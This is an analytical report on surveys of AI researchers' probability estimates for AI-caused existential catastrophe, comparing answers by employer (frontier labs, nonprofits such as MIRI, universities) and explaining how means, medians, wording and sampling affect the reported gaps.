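# Survey evidence on AI catastrophe estimates by researchers' employer

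## What do these surveys ask, and how do they classify employers?

Over the past decade, several research groups have asked people who work on artificial intelligence (AI) to estimate the chance that the technology ends in disaster for humanity. Respondents usually answer with a percentage, which people in the field half-jokingly call a "p(doom)". A few of the surveys also record whether the respondent works at a company, an independent nonprofit or a university. These surveys can help show whether the people who build the most capable AI systems report lower risk than others do, and by how much.

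The evidence is limited. The most complete public figures by named organization come from 44 people who answered two questions in May 2021. Much larger surveys exist, but the largest classifies respondents only by whether they work in industry or academia. The questions also differ so much between surveys that percentages often can't be compared, even when they look comparable.

### Risk estimates and their averages

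An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future potential. The latter includes futures where people survive but never recover what they have lost, for instance because AI systems take control permanently. A risk estimate is the probability a respondent gives to an AI-caused catastrophe, however the survey words it. An employer gap is the difference between the average risk estimates of two employer groups, though "average" needs to be interpreted carefully.

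As an invented example, suppose five researchers answer 2%, 5%, 10%, 15% and 18%. The mean (the sum divided by five) and the median (the middle answer when they are sorted) are both 10%. If only the most worried researcher changes their answer, from 18% to 88%, the mean more than doubles to 24%, but the median stays at 10% because the middle answer is the same.

Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, asked 1,321 AI researchers in October 2023 how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5%, but a minority with very high answers pulled the mean up to 16.2%.

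Both the mean and the median are useful. The median can hide a minority with very high estimates, and most people would want to know if a tenth of the staff at an AI company put the chance of catastrophe at 90%. But in a group of five or ten respondents, one such person can create the entire gap in means between employers. The same data can then have a wide gap in means and none in medians, so readers learn very little from a reported gap unless they know which average was used.

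### Three kinds of employer

A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable general AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. An independent nonprofit is a research or grant-making body outside companies and universities. The third group is universities. *“Existential risk from AI” survey results* (Bensinger, 2021) reports a May 2021 survey sent to people at six organizations. It is the only survey that lets outsiders compare named organizations of all three kinds.

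| Organization in May 2021 | What it was | Employer type |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | AI company that began as a nonprofit | Frontier lab |
| DeepMind | Google's sister company for AI research, now Google DeepMind | Frontier lab |
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) | Nonprofit that studies the dangers of AI smarter than humans | Independent nonprofit |
| Open Philanthropy | Grant-maker that funded several of the others; renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025 | Independent nonprofit |
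| Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) | Research institute at the University of Oxford; closed in 2024 | University |
| Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) | Research center at the University of California, Berkeley | University |

Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded that same year, is missing from the list.

The right-hand column puts FHI and CHAI under "university" because a university employed their staff, but those staff, like MIRI's, had chosen to work on the long-term dangers of AI. A Berkeley professor who works on computer vision and has never thought much about extinction is also an academic, but would probably have more in common with an engineer at a software firm than with a CHAI researcher at the same university. So "university" in the 2021 data and "academia" in a survey of the whole field describe quite different people.

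Funding also crosses employer categories. Open Philanthropy counts as an independent nonprofit, but its grants could pay the salary of a researcher at another organization, and it also funded the survey by Grace and colleagues. Classifying researchers by employer doesn't identify who funds their work or which colleagues they debate AI with.

Job changes also make it harder to classify people by employer. Bensinger, a MIRI employee, also sent his questions to people who had recently left OpenAI. Someone who resigned in April and answered in May could reasonably have written the old employer, a new one or nothing. Some people may leave a lab because of their views about risk, and a survey that classifies people by their current job then counts those views as coming from outside the labs.

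Bensinger made the affiliation field in his survey optional, and 17 of the 44 respondents left it blank (referred to below as "undisclosed affiliation"). Every comparison between organizations in that survey therefore uses only the other 27 respondents. Bensinger standardized the affiliations they typed and combined "CHAI or UC Berkeley" into one group, so the respondents in that group may not all be from CHAI.

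### Why "industry" does not mean "frontier lab"

Larger surveys have enough respondents, but their employer categories are broad. Grace and colleagues wrote to about 20,000 of the people who had published in 2022 at any of six leading AI conferences and journals, and received 2,778 responses. They compare industry with academia but give no breakdown by company. Industry includes anyone employed by a company, so a bank employee who wrote a paper on fraud detection is grouped with someone who trains the largest language models. Most industry researchers do not work at a frontier lab.

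Grouping frontier labs with other companies can hide a large difference between them. In a hypothetical survey, one in ten industry respondents works at a frontier lab. Those lab employees give a mean risk estimate of 5%, while respondents at other companies and those at universities both give a mean of 15%. The industry mean is then 14%, only one point below the academic mean, although the labs are ten points below everyone else. The difference between the industry and academic medians could be zero. A small gap between industry and academia is therefore equally compatible with a large gap between frontier labs and the rest of the field and with no gap between them.

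Grace and colleagues found their respondents through published papers, so their sample could not include lab employees whose companies keep their work secret. We don't know whether lab staff who publish think about risk the same way as colleagues who don't.

### Why estimates from different surveys cannot be subtracted

The 2021 survey names labs but includes hardly any ordinary academics. The large surveys cover thousands of academics without naming any labs. Subtracting a large survey's academic figure from the 2021 survey's OpenAI figure would mix the effect of the employer with differences in the event, the time limit and the form of the answer. Any of these can move an estimate by as much as an employer plausibly could.

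The surveys asked about different events. Bensinger asked how likely it was that the future would turn out to be worth "drastically less than it could have been" because AI systems failed to do what the people deploying them intended. That could include a future in which humanity lives comfortably but achieves a small fraction of what it might have. Grace and colleagues asked about extinction or an equally severe disempowerment, which excludes such a future. One of Bensinger's respondents gave 50% but added that the answer would be more like 15% on the most plausible narrow reading of the question.

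Small changes in wording affect the answers even when the population stays the same. Grace and colleagues asked a different group of their respondents a second version of their extinction question, about extinction or disempowerment caused by human inability to control future AI systems. Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could lead to extinction, so this probability should be the lower of the two. It was higher, with a median of 10% against 5% and a mean of 19.4% against 16.2%. Presumably the mention of lost control made respondents think of a vivid story.

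The gap between two groups' estimates also depends on the event they are asked about. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) is the peer-reviewed account of a 2022 tournament in which specialists on various threats to humanity and "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record in forecasting contests, estimated a range of risks. The specialists put human extinction by 2100, from any cause, at 6% and the superforecasters at 1%. For a disaster that kills at least a tenth of the world's population within five years, the figures were 20% and 9%. Moving from extinction to the milder disaster widens the gap from 5 percentage points to 11 but shrinks it from a factor of six to a factor of about two. A claim that one group is "much more worried" therefore needs to specify the event and whether the gap is measured in points or as a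 ratio.

Time limits have had less consistent effects. Among the researchers whom Grace and colleagues surveyed, adding "within the next 100 years" lowered the mean from 16.2% to 14.4% and left the median at 5%. Estimates changed much more with the time frame in a later project by Ezra Karger's team, which brought together 22 people chosen for their opposed views on AI. Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, describes the project in Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. The worried group put the chance of AI-caused extinction by 2100 at 25% and the sceptical group at 0.1%. Over the next 1,000 years, and for a wider set of bad outcomes that included extinction, the worried group gave 40% and the sceptics 30%. The longer deadline cannot explain all of this narrowing because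 the event changed too, but Karger interprets the disagreement as largely about when AI becomes dangerous.

Grace and colleagues asked respondents directly about extinction. They also had respondents assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and then divide 100% among five outcomes from extremely good to extremely bad. The mean for "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" was 9%, well below the 16.2% from the direct question, even though assuming such powerful machines should, if anything, raise the estimate. The median was 5% for both questions. Perhaps the answer format lowered the mean, because people assign less probability to the worst outcome when they must also assign it to four others.

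The effect was far larger among the general public. Alongside the tournament, the institute surveyed 912 college graduates, largely from the UK and the US according to Williams, who wrote up some of the results with the institute. Answering in percentages, the graduates gave AI-caused extinction by 2100 a median probability of 2%, between the superforecasters' final 0.38% and the AI experts' 3%. The institute then returned to the same pool of people, showed them a list of events of known probability, such as the 1-in-300,000 lifetime chance of dying by lightning, and asked them to fill in the X in "1 in X". The new median was 1 in 30 million, which is 600,000 times smaller than 2%, or 1 in 50.

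This is hard to interpret. One explanation is anchoring, the tendency to answer close to numbers one has just seen, and a follow-up supports it. When the institute cut the least likely events from the list, several respondents chose the lowest number that remained. Karger points out in the interview with Rodriguez and Harris that these respondents may also have been trying to say "very unlikely" with the numbers they had. Asking people to fill in a blank with a percentage also influences their answers, because most people rarely use percentages below 1.

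Examples may also make people's estimates more accurate. During the interview, Rodriguez guessed that an American's chance of dying from a bee or wasp sting was below one in a million. After hearing the figure for lightning, she changed her guess to one in 70,000. Karger put the right answer at around one in 50,000. He did not offer this single guess as proof, but it is a reason not to assume that people's percentage answers reflected their real beliefs and that asking for odds distorted them.

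By September 2024, Karger's institute had not tested whether a change of format shifts experts' answers as much. An institute employee, commenting in a personal capacity under *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, expected a weaker effect because most of the experts had already formed views. Grace and colleagues suspect that their own respondents might be affected to some extent. They add that researchers who had thought more about AI risk gave higher numbers, which makes a fall to one in a million look unlikely. That seems right, but a much smaller effect could still distort a comparison between employers. If a change of format halved people's answers, a 10% group would become a 5% group, and a reader comparing two surveys could easily attribute the difference to where the respondents worked.

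Comparisons within a single survey are safer because everyone answers the same question in the same format, but respondents may still interpret its wording differently. For example, a MIRI researcher used to thinking about the value of the far future may not read "drastically less than it could have been" the same way as an engineer at OpenAI, so the two could give different numbers even if they expect much the same future.

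## What did the 2021 survey of AI safety organizations find?

Rob Bensinger's May 2021 survey began as a way to settle an argument about an estimate in Carlsmith (2021), *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*. The report put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2070 from AI systems that seek power against human wishes at about 5%. Carlsmith wrote it for Open Philanthropy, but the estimate was his own. Two days after the report appeared, Bensinger commented that 5% meant being 95% sure that no such disaster would happen by 2070, which seemed to him far too confident. He also complained that people who worry about AI tend to publish estimates on the low side.

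In the same exchange, Bensinger repeated a claim he had first made in September 2017. He expected at least 80% of safety researchers at OpenAI, DeepMind, MIRI, CHAI and FHI to put the chance above 10% for a disaster in which researchers fail to solve some technical safety problem and humanity permanently loses much of its future's value. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, asked if he wanted to bet on it. Carlsmith, who had consulted several such specialists for his report, replied that the claim didn't fit well with his own evidence about researchers outside MIRI. Bensinger began sending out the survey three days after his comment.

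Rob Bensinger ran the survey to find out how worried safety researchers were as a group. He also suspected that the organizations disagreed with each other, but he left most of the analysis to others.

### Two questions about the same loss

Both questions asked how likely it was that the future would be worth drastically less than it could have been, but each specified a different cause.

Question 1 was about the effects of a shortage of technical AI safety research, which Bensinger defined as good technical work on how to get highly capable AI systems to produce reliably good long-term outcomes. He set a very high bar for "enough" research, asking respondents to compare our future with that of an otherwise similar world that made a huge effort on safety. For example, that world might run software copies of ten thousand top researchers' brains and have them work together for what they would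 experience as 200 years. They would finish well before anyone built artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches humans across most kinds of thinking.

Question 2 did not mention research, and the cause it specified was AI systems not doing what the people deploying them wanted. Someone who thinks that even ten thousand researchers with 200 years would probably fail should give a low answer to question 1 and a high answer to question 2. A MIRI researcher who answered 26% and 66% reasoned along these lines, suggesting that the companies building AI might ignore a solution or apply it badly, that a safe system might always be less capable and be outcompeted, or that there might be no solution.

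One respondent gave a lower answer to question 2 (5%) than to question 1 (10%), reasoning that such an enormous effort might also prevent disasters unrelated to disobedient AI, such as nuclear war. Only five of the 43 people who gave single numbers gave a lower answer to question 2, while 29 gave a higher one and nine gave the same answer twice, by a count of the anonymized spreadsheet that Bensinger published with his results.

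Question 2 is better for comparing employers, because two people who are equally worried about AI could easily answer question 1 differently if they disagree about how much research can achieve. But question 2 doesn't cover every AI catastrophe. It excludes a case where a dictator uses an obedient AI system to seize permanent control of the world, because the system would have done what its deployer wanted.

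The threshold for "drastically" was also unclear. One respondent couldn't tell whether the phrase covered a future that was far better than the present but could have been better still, and answered 20% to both questions as a compromise. Bensinger later told readers that he would count losing a tenth of the future's value as an existential catastrophe, while others reserved the term for losing most of it. He had left the threshold vague because he thought many AI catastrophes would be bad enough to meet any of these definitions, but he said he might include a number if he ran the survey again.

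### How the survey reached each organization

Bensinger sent the survey directly to MIRI's research team and to people who had recently left OpenAI, most of whom Beth Barnes of OpenAI had suggested. He later described the former OpenAI group as what would become Anthropic. He asked a representative at each of OpenAI, DeepMind, FHI, CHAI and Open Philanthropy to forward the survey to everyone who researched long-term AI topics or had done a lot of such work in the past.

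Barnes posted the survey in an OpenAI chat channel with 85 members and told them to reply only if they fit the description. FHI's representative sent it to a fairly large group and thought that five to eight of them might not qualify. CHAI's representative gave the number of recipients from memory. Bensinger's total of about 117 recipients includes Barnes's guess about how many people in the channel qualified, so both the total and the 38% response rate he calculated from 44 answers are rough.

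These recruitment routes affect who each employer label represents. Bensinger chose the 17 recipients at MIRI himself, while OpenAI staff decided for themselves whether they were the kind of researcher he wanted. Three of the ten people who named FHI ticked neither the box for substantial work on technical safety nor the one for AI strategy and governance, so the FHI figures partly reflect the institute's general staff.

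The survey ran from May 3 to May 26, and some people didn't receive it until May 17. The delay seems to have made little difference, since about 30% of those who received it in the first days answered and named an employer, compared with about 28% of those who received it last.

### Answers by organization

Across the whole survey, *“Existential risk from AI” survey results* gives a mean of about 30% and a median of 20% for question 1, and a mean of about 40% and a median of 30% for question 2. The table below breaks down the answers to question 2. Bensinger published the unmarked averages, some of them in replies to readers. The averages marked with an asterisk, and all the lowest and highest answers, are new calculations from his spreadsheet.

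| Affiliation given | Answers | Mean | Median | Lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | 5 | 80% | 70% | 66% to 98% |
| OpenAI | 6 | 21% | 26% | 2% to 30% |
| FHI | 10 | 27% | 15%* | 10% to 56% |
| Open Philanthropy | 4 | 35% | 43%* | 6% to 50% |
| CHAI or UC Berkeley | 2 | 39% | 39%* | 15% and 63% |
| DeepMind | 0 | – | – | – |
| Undisclosed | 17 (16 with a single number) | 45% | 35% | 3% to 95% |

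MIRI's respondents gave much higher estimates than those at other organizations. On question 2, the lowest answer from MIRI's five respondents was 66%, while the highest from the 22 people who named another organization was 63%, from someone at CHAI or Berkeley. The gap is less clear on question 1, where the MIRI researcher quoted above gave 26%, but MIRI's mean was still 70%, compared with 19% for the other 22. Including MIRI raises the mean answer to question 2 from 28% to 37% among the 27 respondents who named an employer.

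Seventeen people didn't disclose their affiliation, which complicates the comparison between MIRI and the other organizations. Five of them gave 70% or more. Those five may work at MIRI, or some may work at other organizations and be as worried as MIRI's staff, but the data don't show which. A later section covers how much the blank answers could change the comparison.

OpenAI had the lowest mean of any organization, but not the lowest median. Its mean was 6 percentage points lower than FHI's, while its median was 11 points higher. The order also reversed on question 1, where OpenAI's mean was 13% to FHI's 19%, and its median was 12.5% to FHI's 10%. The same 16 people answered both questions, so the second reversal is not independent confirmation of the first.

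The reversal comes from how FHI's answers to question 2 were distributed. Six of the ten were between 10% and 15%, and the other four were between 40% and 56%, so none was close to the mean of 27%. The median was 15%, but it would have been 40% if two of the six respondents with lower answers had said 40%. At OpenAI, three of the six respondents answered 30%, and the other three answered 22%, 10% and 2%. A typical OpenAI respondent was therefore more worried than a typical FHI respondent, but four FHI respondents were more worried than any OpenAI respondent.

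Even the gap in means may come from how people read the question. Two of the four worried FHI respondents said they would give a lower number on another reading. One, mentioned earlier, answered 50% but would have answered about 15% on a narrow reading. The other answered 56% after deciding that Bensinger meant AI systems that do things that are bad for the future overall, but would have answered about 38% to the literal wording. With these two lower numbers, FHI's mean falls from 27% to 21.5%, less than one point above OpenAI's.

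The 21.5% figure isn't a reliable correction, because respondents with low estimates may have had alternative readings that they didn't write down. Bensinger noticed that people with high estimates left many more substantive comments than those with low ones. Still, the gap between OpenAI's staff and FHI's nearly disappears when two people reinterpret a phrase, so it is weak evidence that the two groups expected different futures.

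### How the grouping changes the employer gap

Using this survey to compare a frontier lab with other employers requires choosing which employers to include. Each grouping below seems reasonable, and all figures for combined groups are calculated from the spreadsheet.

| Group (question 2) | Answers | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier lab: OpenAI | 6 | 21% | 26% |
| Everyone else who named an employer | 21 | 42% | 50% |
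| The same group without MIRI | 16 | 30% | 25% |
| Independent nonprofits: MIRI and Open Philanthropy | 9 | 60% | 66% |
| Open Philanthropy alone | 4 | 35% | 43% |
| Universities: FHI and CHAI or Berkeley | 12 | 29% | 15% |

OpenAI employees gave lower estimates than respondents at independent nonprofits, by 39 points in means and 40 in medians, but their median was 11 points higher than the university group's. Lab employees can therefore accurately be described as less worried or more worried than other researchers, depending on which comparison is reported.

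The nonprofit figure is particularly misleading. MIRI supplied five of the nine answers, and its mean is more than twice Open Philanthropy's, so 60% describes neither organization well. The combined mean also depends on how many people from each organization replied. With four answers from MIRI and five from Open Philanthropy, and the same average at each, it would have been about 55%.

The gap between OpenAI and the other respondents depends heavily on MIRI. OpenAI's median is 24 points lower than that of the other respondents when MIRI is included, but one point higher when it is excluded. OpenAI's mean is still 10 points lower without MIRI, which could reflect a real difference between OpenAI and the other three organizations. But only six people from OpenAI responded, and none answered above 30%. A seventh who shared MIRI's views and answered 90% would have raised OpenAI's mean from 21%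 to 31%, slightly above the 30% for the others.

MIRI's researchers were far more pessimistic in the 2021 survey than respondents who named any other organization. I don't think the survey supports a general claim about nonprofits and labs. MIRI is an independent nonprofit, but so is Open Philanthropy, whose four respondents gave answers between 6% and 50%. Something more specific than the type of employer must explain most of the difference.

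### What readers expected

Before releasing the results, Bensinger published the methods in *Predict responses to the “existential risk from AI” survey* (2021) and invited readers to guess the answers. One reader forecast each organization's mean answer to question 2: 60% for MIRI, 18% for CHAI, 15% for OpenAI, 11% for FHI and 8% for both DeepMind and Open Philanthropy. Every forecast that could be checked was too low, and the reader concluded that the forecasts had been systematically wrong.

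This reader correctly expected MIRI's estimates to be far above the rest, but also expected OpenAI's staff to be more worried than those at FHI and Open Philanthropy. OpenAI's mean was below both. At least one person who followed the subject closely enough to make detailed forecasts therefore didn't expect a company building AI to report the lowest risk, even if that seems predictable in hindsight.

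A second reader predicted a mean of 14% and a median of 6% for question 1, while the actual figures were 30% and 20%. This reader also guessed too low for respondents outside MIRI, predicting a mean of 7%, while those who named other organizations averaged 19%. A third reader came closer, guessing around 20% for both questions.

Such low forecasts are consistent with Bensinger's complaint that published estimates understated what researchers believed, since readers would have based their guesses partly on those estimates. They would also be consistent with worried people being more likely to answer the survey. Bensinger's position at MIRI might have affected the results too.

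### The prediction that failed

Bensinger had predicted that at least 80% of safety researchers at the five organizations would give a probability above 10%. He tested this on question 1, which he considered reasonably close to his original claim. He counted only people who named one of the five organizations and ticked at least one of the two research boxes, which left 19 respondents. Only 11 of them (58%) gave more than 10%. Among those who had done a lot of technical safety research, 10 out of 15 (67%) did.

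Bensinger said this was far from what he had predicted. He thought views in the field had probably shifted since 2017, but also that the result cast some doubt on his original claim and that he should have hedged more when repeating it. He deserves credit for publishing a result that went against his prediction, especially after using the claim to criticize other people's numbers.

However, five of the eight researchers who didn't exceed 10% answered exactly 10%. If Bensinger had predicted "at least 10%" instead of "more than 10%", 16 of the 19 (84%) would have counted, and he would have been right. On question 2, 15 of the same 19 (79%) gave more than 10%, just short of the 80% he had predicted.

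People tend to answer in round numbers, so a 10% threshold separates respondents who may hardly differ, and the choice of threshold can substantially change the reported share. Of the 43 people who gave single numbers, 39 (91%) put at least 10% on question 2, and Bensinger has since cited that figure as a sign of how worried researchers are. The 58% and the 91% come from the same spreadsheet but use different questions, thresholds and sets of respondents.

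Bensinger didn't break down his test by employer, but the spreadsheet makes that possible. All five MIRI researchers gave more than 10% on question 1, as did two of the five from OpenAI (40%) and four of the nine from FHI and CHAI or Berkeley (44%). The shares for the lab and the universities are almost the same. Carlsmith's doubts about researchers outside MIRI look justified, because only six of these 14 gave more than 10%.

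### How firmly respondents held their numbers

Many respondents warned that their estimates were uncertain or unstable, or that they might answer differently with more time. These warnings matter most for the smallest groups. The two people from CHAI or Berkeley gave 15% and 63% on question 2. The first had spent about three minutes on the survey, though many days on related issues. The second wrote that a few more hours of thought, or a change of mood, could easily move their answers by tens of percentage points. The group's average of 39% therefore rests on one quick guess and one unstable estimate.

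An FHI respondent who gave 40% wrote that people shouldn't take the numbers seriously. At Open Philanthropy, one respondent answered off the cuff and hadn't worked on AI for about four years, and another said they had hardly thought about the probabilities. A respondent with an undisclosed affiliation refused to give single numbers and wrote 10% to 50% for question 1 and 10% to 90% for question 2. The averages exclude this person, although such wide ranges may be more honest than many of the precise answers.

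Some respondents were more sure of their estimates. The OpenAI respondent with the lowest estimates, 1.9% and 2%, wrote that they took these probabilities quite seriously. They also put the chance that humans will build AGI at about 94%, so their low estimates didn't rest on a belief that AGI would never arrive. Another OpenAI respondent, who gave 10% and 30%, had worked in the field for about six years and said their estimates had hardly changed in the last two. They took this as a reason to look for evidence that might change their mind.

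If people at every organization were equally unsure, their shifting answers would add noise without favoring any employer. Most of that noise would cancel out in a group of thousands, but in a group of two, four or six, one person feeling more pessimistic that day can change the ranking of the organizations.

### Six people at one frontier lab

All of the survey's identifiable evidence about frontier labs comes from the six people who named OpenAI, some of whom may already have left the company. The DeepMind row in the table is empty, but DeepMind staff could be among the 17 people who left the field blank, as could the people who were about to found Anthropic.

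The six respondents also answered a year and a half before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The systems, the companies and the public debate have changed a lot since then, and people who join a lab today know much more about what they are joining than people did before 2021. We can't infer from the survey whether current lab employees are more or less worried than those six were.

More recent statements from lab employees come from people who chose to speak in public. In 2026 the nonprofit Palisade Research released video interviews with twelve current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. According to *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, an article on the Czech technology site SMARTmania, Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of human extinction at about one half.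 Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said at least 10%. Both figures are well above the 2% from OpenAI's least worried respondent in 2021, but Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts. It acknowledges that members of safety teams are overrepresented and that the people who agreed were mostly those with something to say, so we could learn very little about their colleagues' views from an average of their estimates.

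## Do industry and academic AI researchers give different estimates?

In the survey by Grace and colleagues, which the Berkeley research group AI Impacts ran in October 2023, industry and academic researchers both gave a median estimate of 5% for the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment.

The medians are equal, so the typical industry researcher and the typical academic seem about equally worried, although the means could still differ considerably.

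The team published the results in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in October 2025, two years after the survey. AI Impacts ran similar surveys in 2016, 2022 and 2024, so it has collected newer data than the 2023 comparison.

### How AI Impacts recruited respondents

Unlike Bensinger, the AI Impacts team wrote to every researcher directly. It found email addresses for 92% of the authors it had identified from five conferences (NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. About 1,600 of the emails bounced, and 2,778 of the remaining 18,459 people (15%) responded.

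AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes a pilot that offered $50 to 1,003 randomly chosen researchers and nothing to another 1,003. The group offered money responded at a substantially higher rate, so the team then offered $50 to everyone, as a gift card, a prepaid card or a donation to charity. The survey took about 16 minutes.

The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk. It also said the team would anonymize the results, which may have reassured anyone whose employer would dislike their answer.

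Each person was randomly given one of the three versions of the extinction question. Nearly everyone also divided 100% probability among the five possible long-run outcomes of AI that outperforms humans at every task.

### What each sector answered

The 5% medians come from the extinction question, but Grace and colleagues don't specify whether the comparison combines all three versions of it. They give more detail for the long-run question, and the last two columns of the table below cover all 2,704 people who answered it.

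| Long-run outcome | Industry median | Academia median | Overall median | Overall mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 12.75% | 10% | 10% | 23% |
| On balance good | 30% | 25% | 25% | 29% |
| More or less neutral | 20% | 20% | 20% | 21% |
| On balance bad | 15% | 15% | 15% | 18% |
| Extremely bad (e.g. human extinction) | 5% | 5% | 5% | 9% |

Industry researchers' median probabilities were slightly higher than academics' for both good outcomes and the same for the rest. If these medians are representative, industry researchers are slightly more hopeful about AI but no less worried about the worst outcome.

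The gap between the academic median of 10% and the industry median of 12.75% may reflect only a small difference in how many people gave low answers. Hardly anyone would type 12.75%, so it is presumably the midpoint between two middle answers, such as 12.5% and 13%. In that case, half of the industry respondents answered less than 12.75% and half answered more. At least half of the academics answered 10% or less. If 51% of them did, the share of low answers would be nearly the same in both groups. The difference could also be much larger.

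The medians also don't show which outcomes industry researchers considered less likely than academics did. Each person's five answers had to add up to 100%, so a sector with a higher mean for good outcomes must have a lower mean for at least one other outcome. Medians don't have to add up to 100%, and here industry's add up to 82.75% and academia's to 75%. Industry researchers may have given less probability to the neutral outcome, which would leave the risk estimates unchanged, or less to the worst outcome without changing its median.

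The paper doesn't report the mean estimate for each sector, which would settle this question, or the number of respondents in each. The team has released the anonymized answers, so outsiders could calculate both if the file records each person's sector.

Where respondents studied, rather than who employs them, might explain the small difference in optimism. People who took their first degree in Asia gave median probabilities of 15% and 30% to the two good outcomes, so industry researchers would look more optimistic than academics if a larger share of them had studied there.

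### How equal medians can hide a gap

As in the 2021 survey, many respondents chose the same round numbers, so a small difference in views between the sectors might not show up in the medians.

On the long-run question, 58% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, and 38% gave it at least 10%. About a fifth therefore answered at least 5% but less than 10%, and most of these presumably wrote exactly 5%. The median stays at 5% as long as the middle respondent is in this group, so the other answers could change a lot without changing the median.

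For example, suppose 20% of researchers in each sector estimate the risk at 5%. In industry, 32% estimate it at 30% and 48% at 1%, while in academia those two shares are reversed. Academics are then one and a half times as likely as industry researchers to give the high estimate, and their mean is about 16% compared with 11% in industry, but both medians are 5%.

The survey's own results suggest that, in practice, the median answer to the long-run question isn't much use for detecting differences between groups. Grace and colleagues break the answers down by sector, by region and by how much thought respondents had given the subject, and every group has a median of 5% for the worst outcome. Yet on the extinction question, respondents from Asia had a median of 10%, twice that of North Americans and Europeans.

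The three versions of the extinction question show the same effect.

| What the question asked about | Answers | Gave 10% or more | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 41% | 5% | 14.4% |
| AI advances, no time limit | 1,321 | 47% | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control AI | 661 | 51% | 10% | 19.4% |

The share of respondents who gave 10% or more rises by six percentage points from the first row to the second, while the median stays the same. From the second row to the third, the share rises by only four points, but the median doubles. If the rows were three employers, a reader who saw only the medians would conclude that staff at the first two were equally worried and staff at the third were twice as worried. The shares and means increase more gradually.

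Industry and academic researchers can have the same median estimate even when their views differ moderately, and medians of 5% and 10% can make a small difference look larger than it is. A comparison of the two sectors would be more informative if it also included the mean and the share of respondents above a few thresholds.

The median industry estimate was 5%, so at least half of the industry respondents put the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment at 5% or higher. As a group, then, the industry researchers who answered don't dismiss the risk, whatever the gap in means between industry and academia.

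### Who answered from industry

Industry researchers were less likely than academics to take part. Grace and colleagues looked up public information about random samples of 369 people who had responded and 589 who hadn't. They found that industry researchers were only 61% as common among respondents as among nonrespondents, the largest difference for any characteristic they checked. With an overall response rate of 15%, this implies that just under 10% of industry researchers responded. The wording in their earlier preprint, which compares industry's response rate with the average for everyone contacted, implies about 9%.

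Having fewer industry respondents shifts the survey's overall results toward academics' views. It distorts a comparison between the sectors only if the one-tenth of industry researchers who responded think differently from those who didn't.

Industry and academic researchers might differ in their estimates even though their medians in the survey were equal. A $50 payment probably matters less to a well-paid company researcher than to a doctoral student, so industry researchers may have needed another reason to spend 16 minutes on the survey, such as an interest in the future of AI. If interested people are also more worried, the industry median would be too high, and industry researchers could actually be less worried than academics. The industry median could also be too low, since people who are excited about AI may enjoy making predictions about it. The survey has no direct evidence for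 either possibility, because nobody knows what the people who didn't respond would have answered.

### Do AI Impacts' funding and framing steer the answers?

Some critics distrust the survey as a whole. Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund paid for it. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Katja Grace answers objections to the method and describes the suspicion that her team might subtly adjust the survey to get results its funders would like.

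Grace replies that money for this kind of work has been easy to find, so the team has little reason to please anyone in particular. Much of the funding also goes to the respondents, to reduce bias. She thinks it would be strange to spend $100,000 making the sample more representative and then bias it again out of obligation to the funders. She concedes that a team that only wanted to look unbiased might do this, but says it doesn't match how she has seen decisions made.

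That argument about motives comes from the person whose motives are in question, so it won't persuade everyone. The survey's design is better evidence. The team registered its analysis plan in advance and published the questions, most of which have stayed the same since 2016. This leaves less room to adjust the survey after seeing the answers, though the original questions could still have been slanted.

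A more plausible problem is that people who worry about AI may be more willing to answer. Grace accepts that AI safety researchers are probably overrepresented, but estimates that they make up a small part of the sample. Only 10.3% of respondents said they were particularly interested in the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, and those who had barely thought about the subject also gave a median estimate of 5%.

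She also argues that few people could have stayed away because of the questions about extinction. About 15% of those who opened the survey left without answering anything, but they could have seen at most three pages, and only the third mentioned extinction. Among those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end. In Grace's worst case, the people who dropped out were the least worried 5%, and the least worried 5% of those who remained skipped the second question about extinction, but the medians would still be 5%.

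This calculation works because so many people answer 5%, which makes the median hard to bias, though also bad at revealing a gap between groups. Grace's defense of the 5% headline figure is therefore fairly strong, but it doesn't extend to the means, which depend heavily on the minority with high estimates. If worried people were twice as likely to respond, the mean could be well above the true figure.

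The wording of the questions also matters. Half of the respondents to one question gave the number of years until AI had a 50% chance of outperforming humans at every task, and the result was 17 years. The other half gave probabilities for fixed dates, which put the same point 34 years away. AI Impacts considers it a strength of the survey that the team tests different wordings and reports the results. This is a good reason to trust the team's honesty, but not any particular number, because a question asked with only one wording might be just as sensitive.

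These problems would not necessarily affect a comparison between sectors. The software assigned the versions at random, so industry researchers and academics should have seen roughly the same mix. A wording that raised everyone's estimates equally would not change the gap between the two groups' means.

The gap in medians is less reliable, because a bias that is the same in both sectors can create a gap that looks large. Suppose 45% of industry researchers and 49% of academics would give an estimate of 10% or more in response to a neutral question, and both medians are 5%. A leading question that raises each share by two points would leave the industry median at 5% and raise the academic median to 10%.

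Bias can also differ between the sectors. Grace suggests that industry researchers are probably more likely than academics to recognize her team, whose names and affiliations appeared in the invitation. She defends the headline result by arguing that if recognition were inflating the estimates, it should do so more in some groups than in others, but every group she checked had a median of at least 5%.

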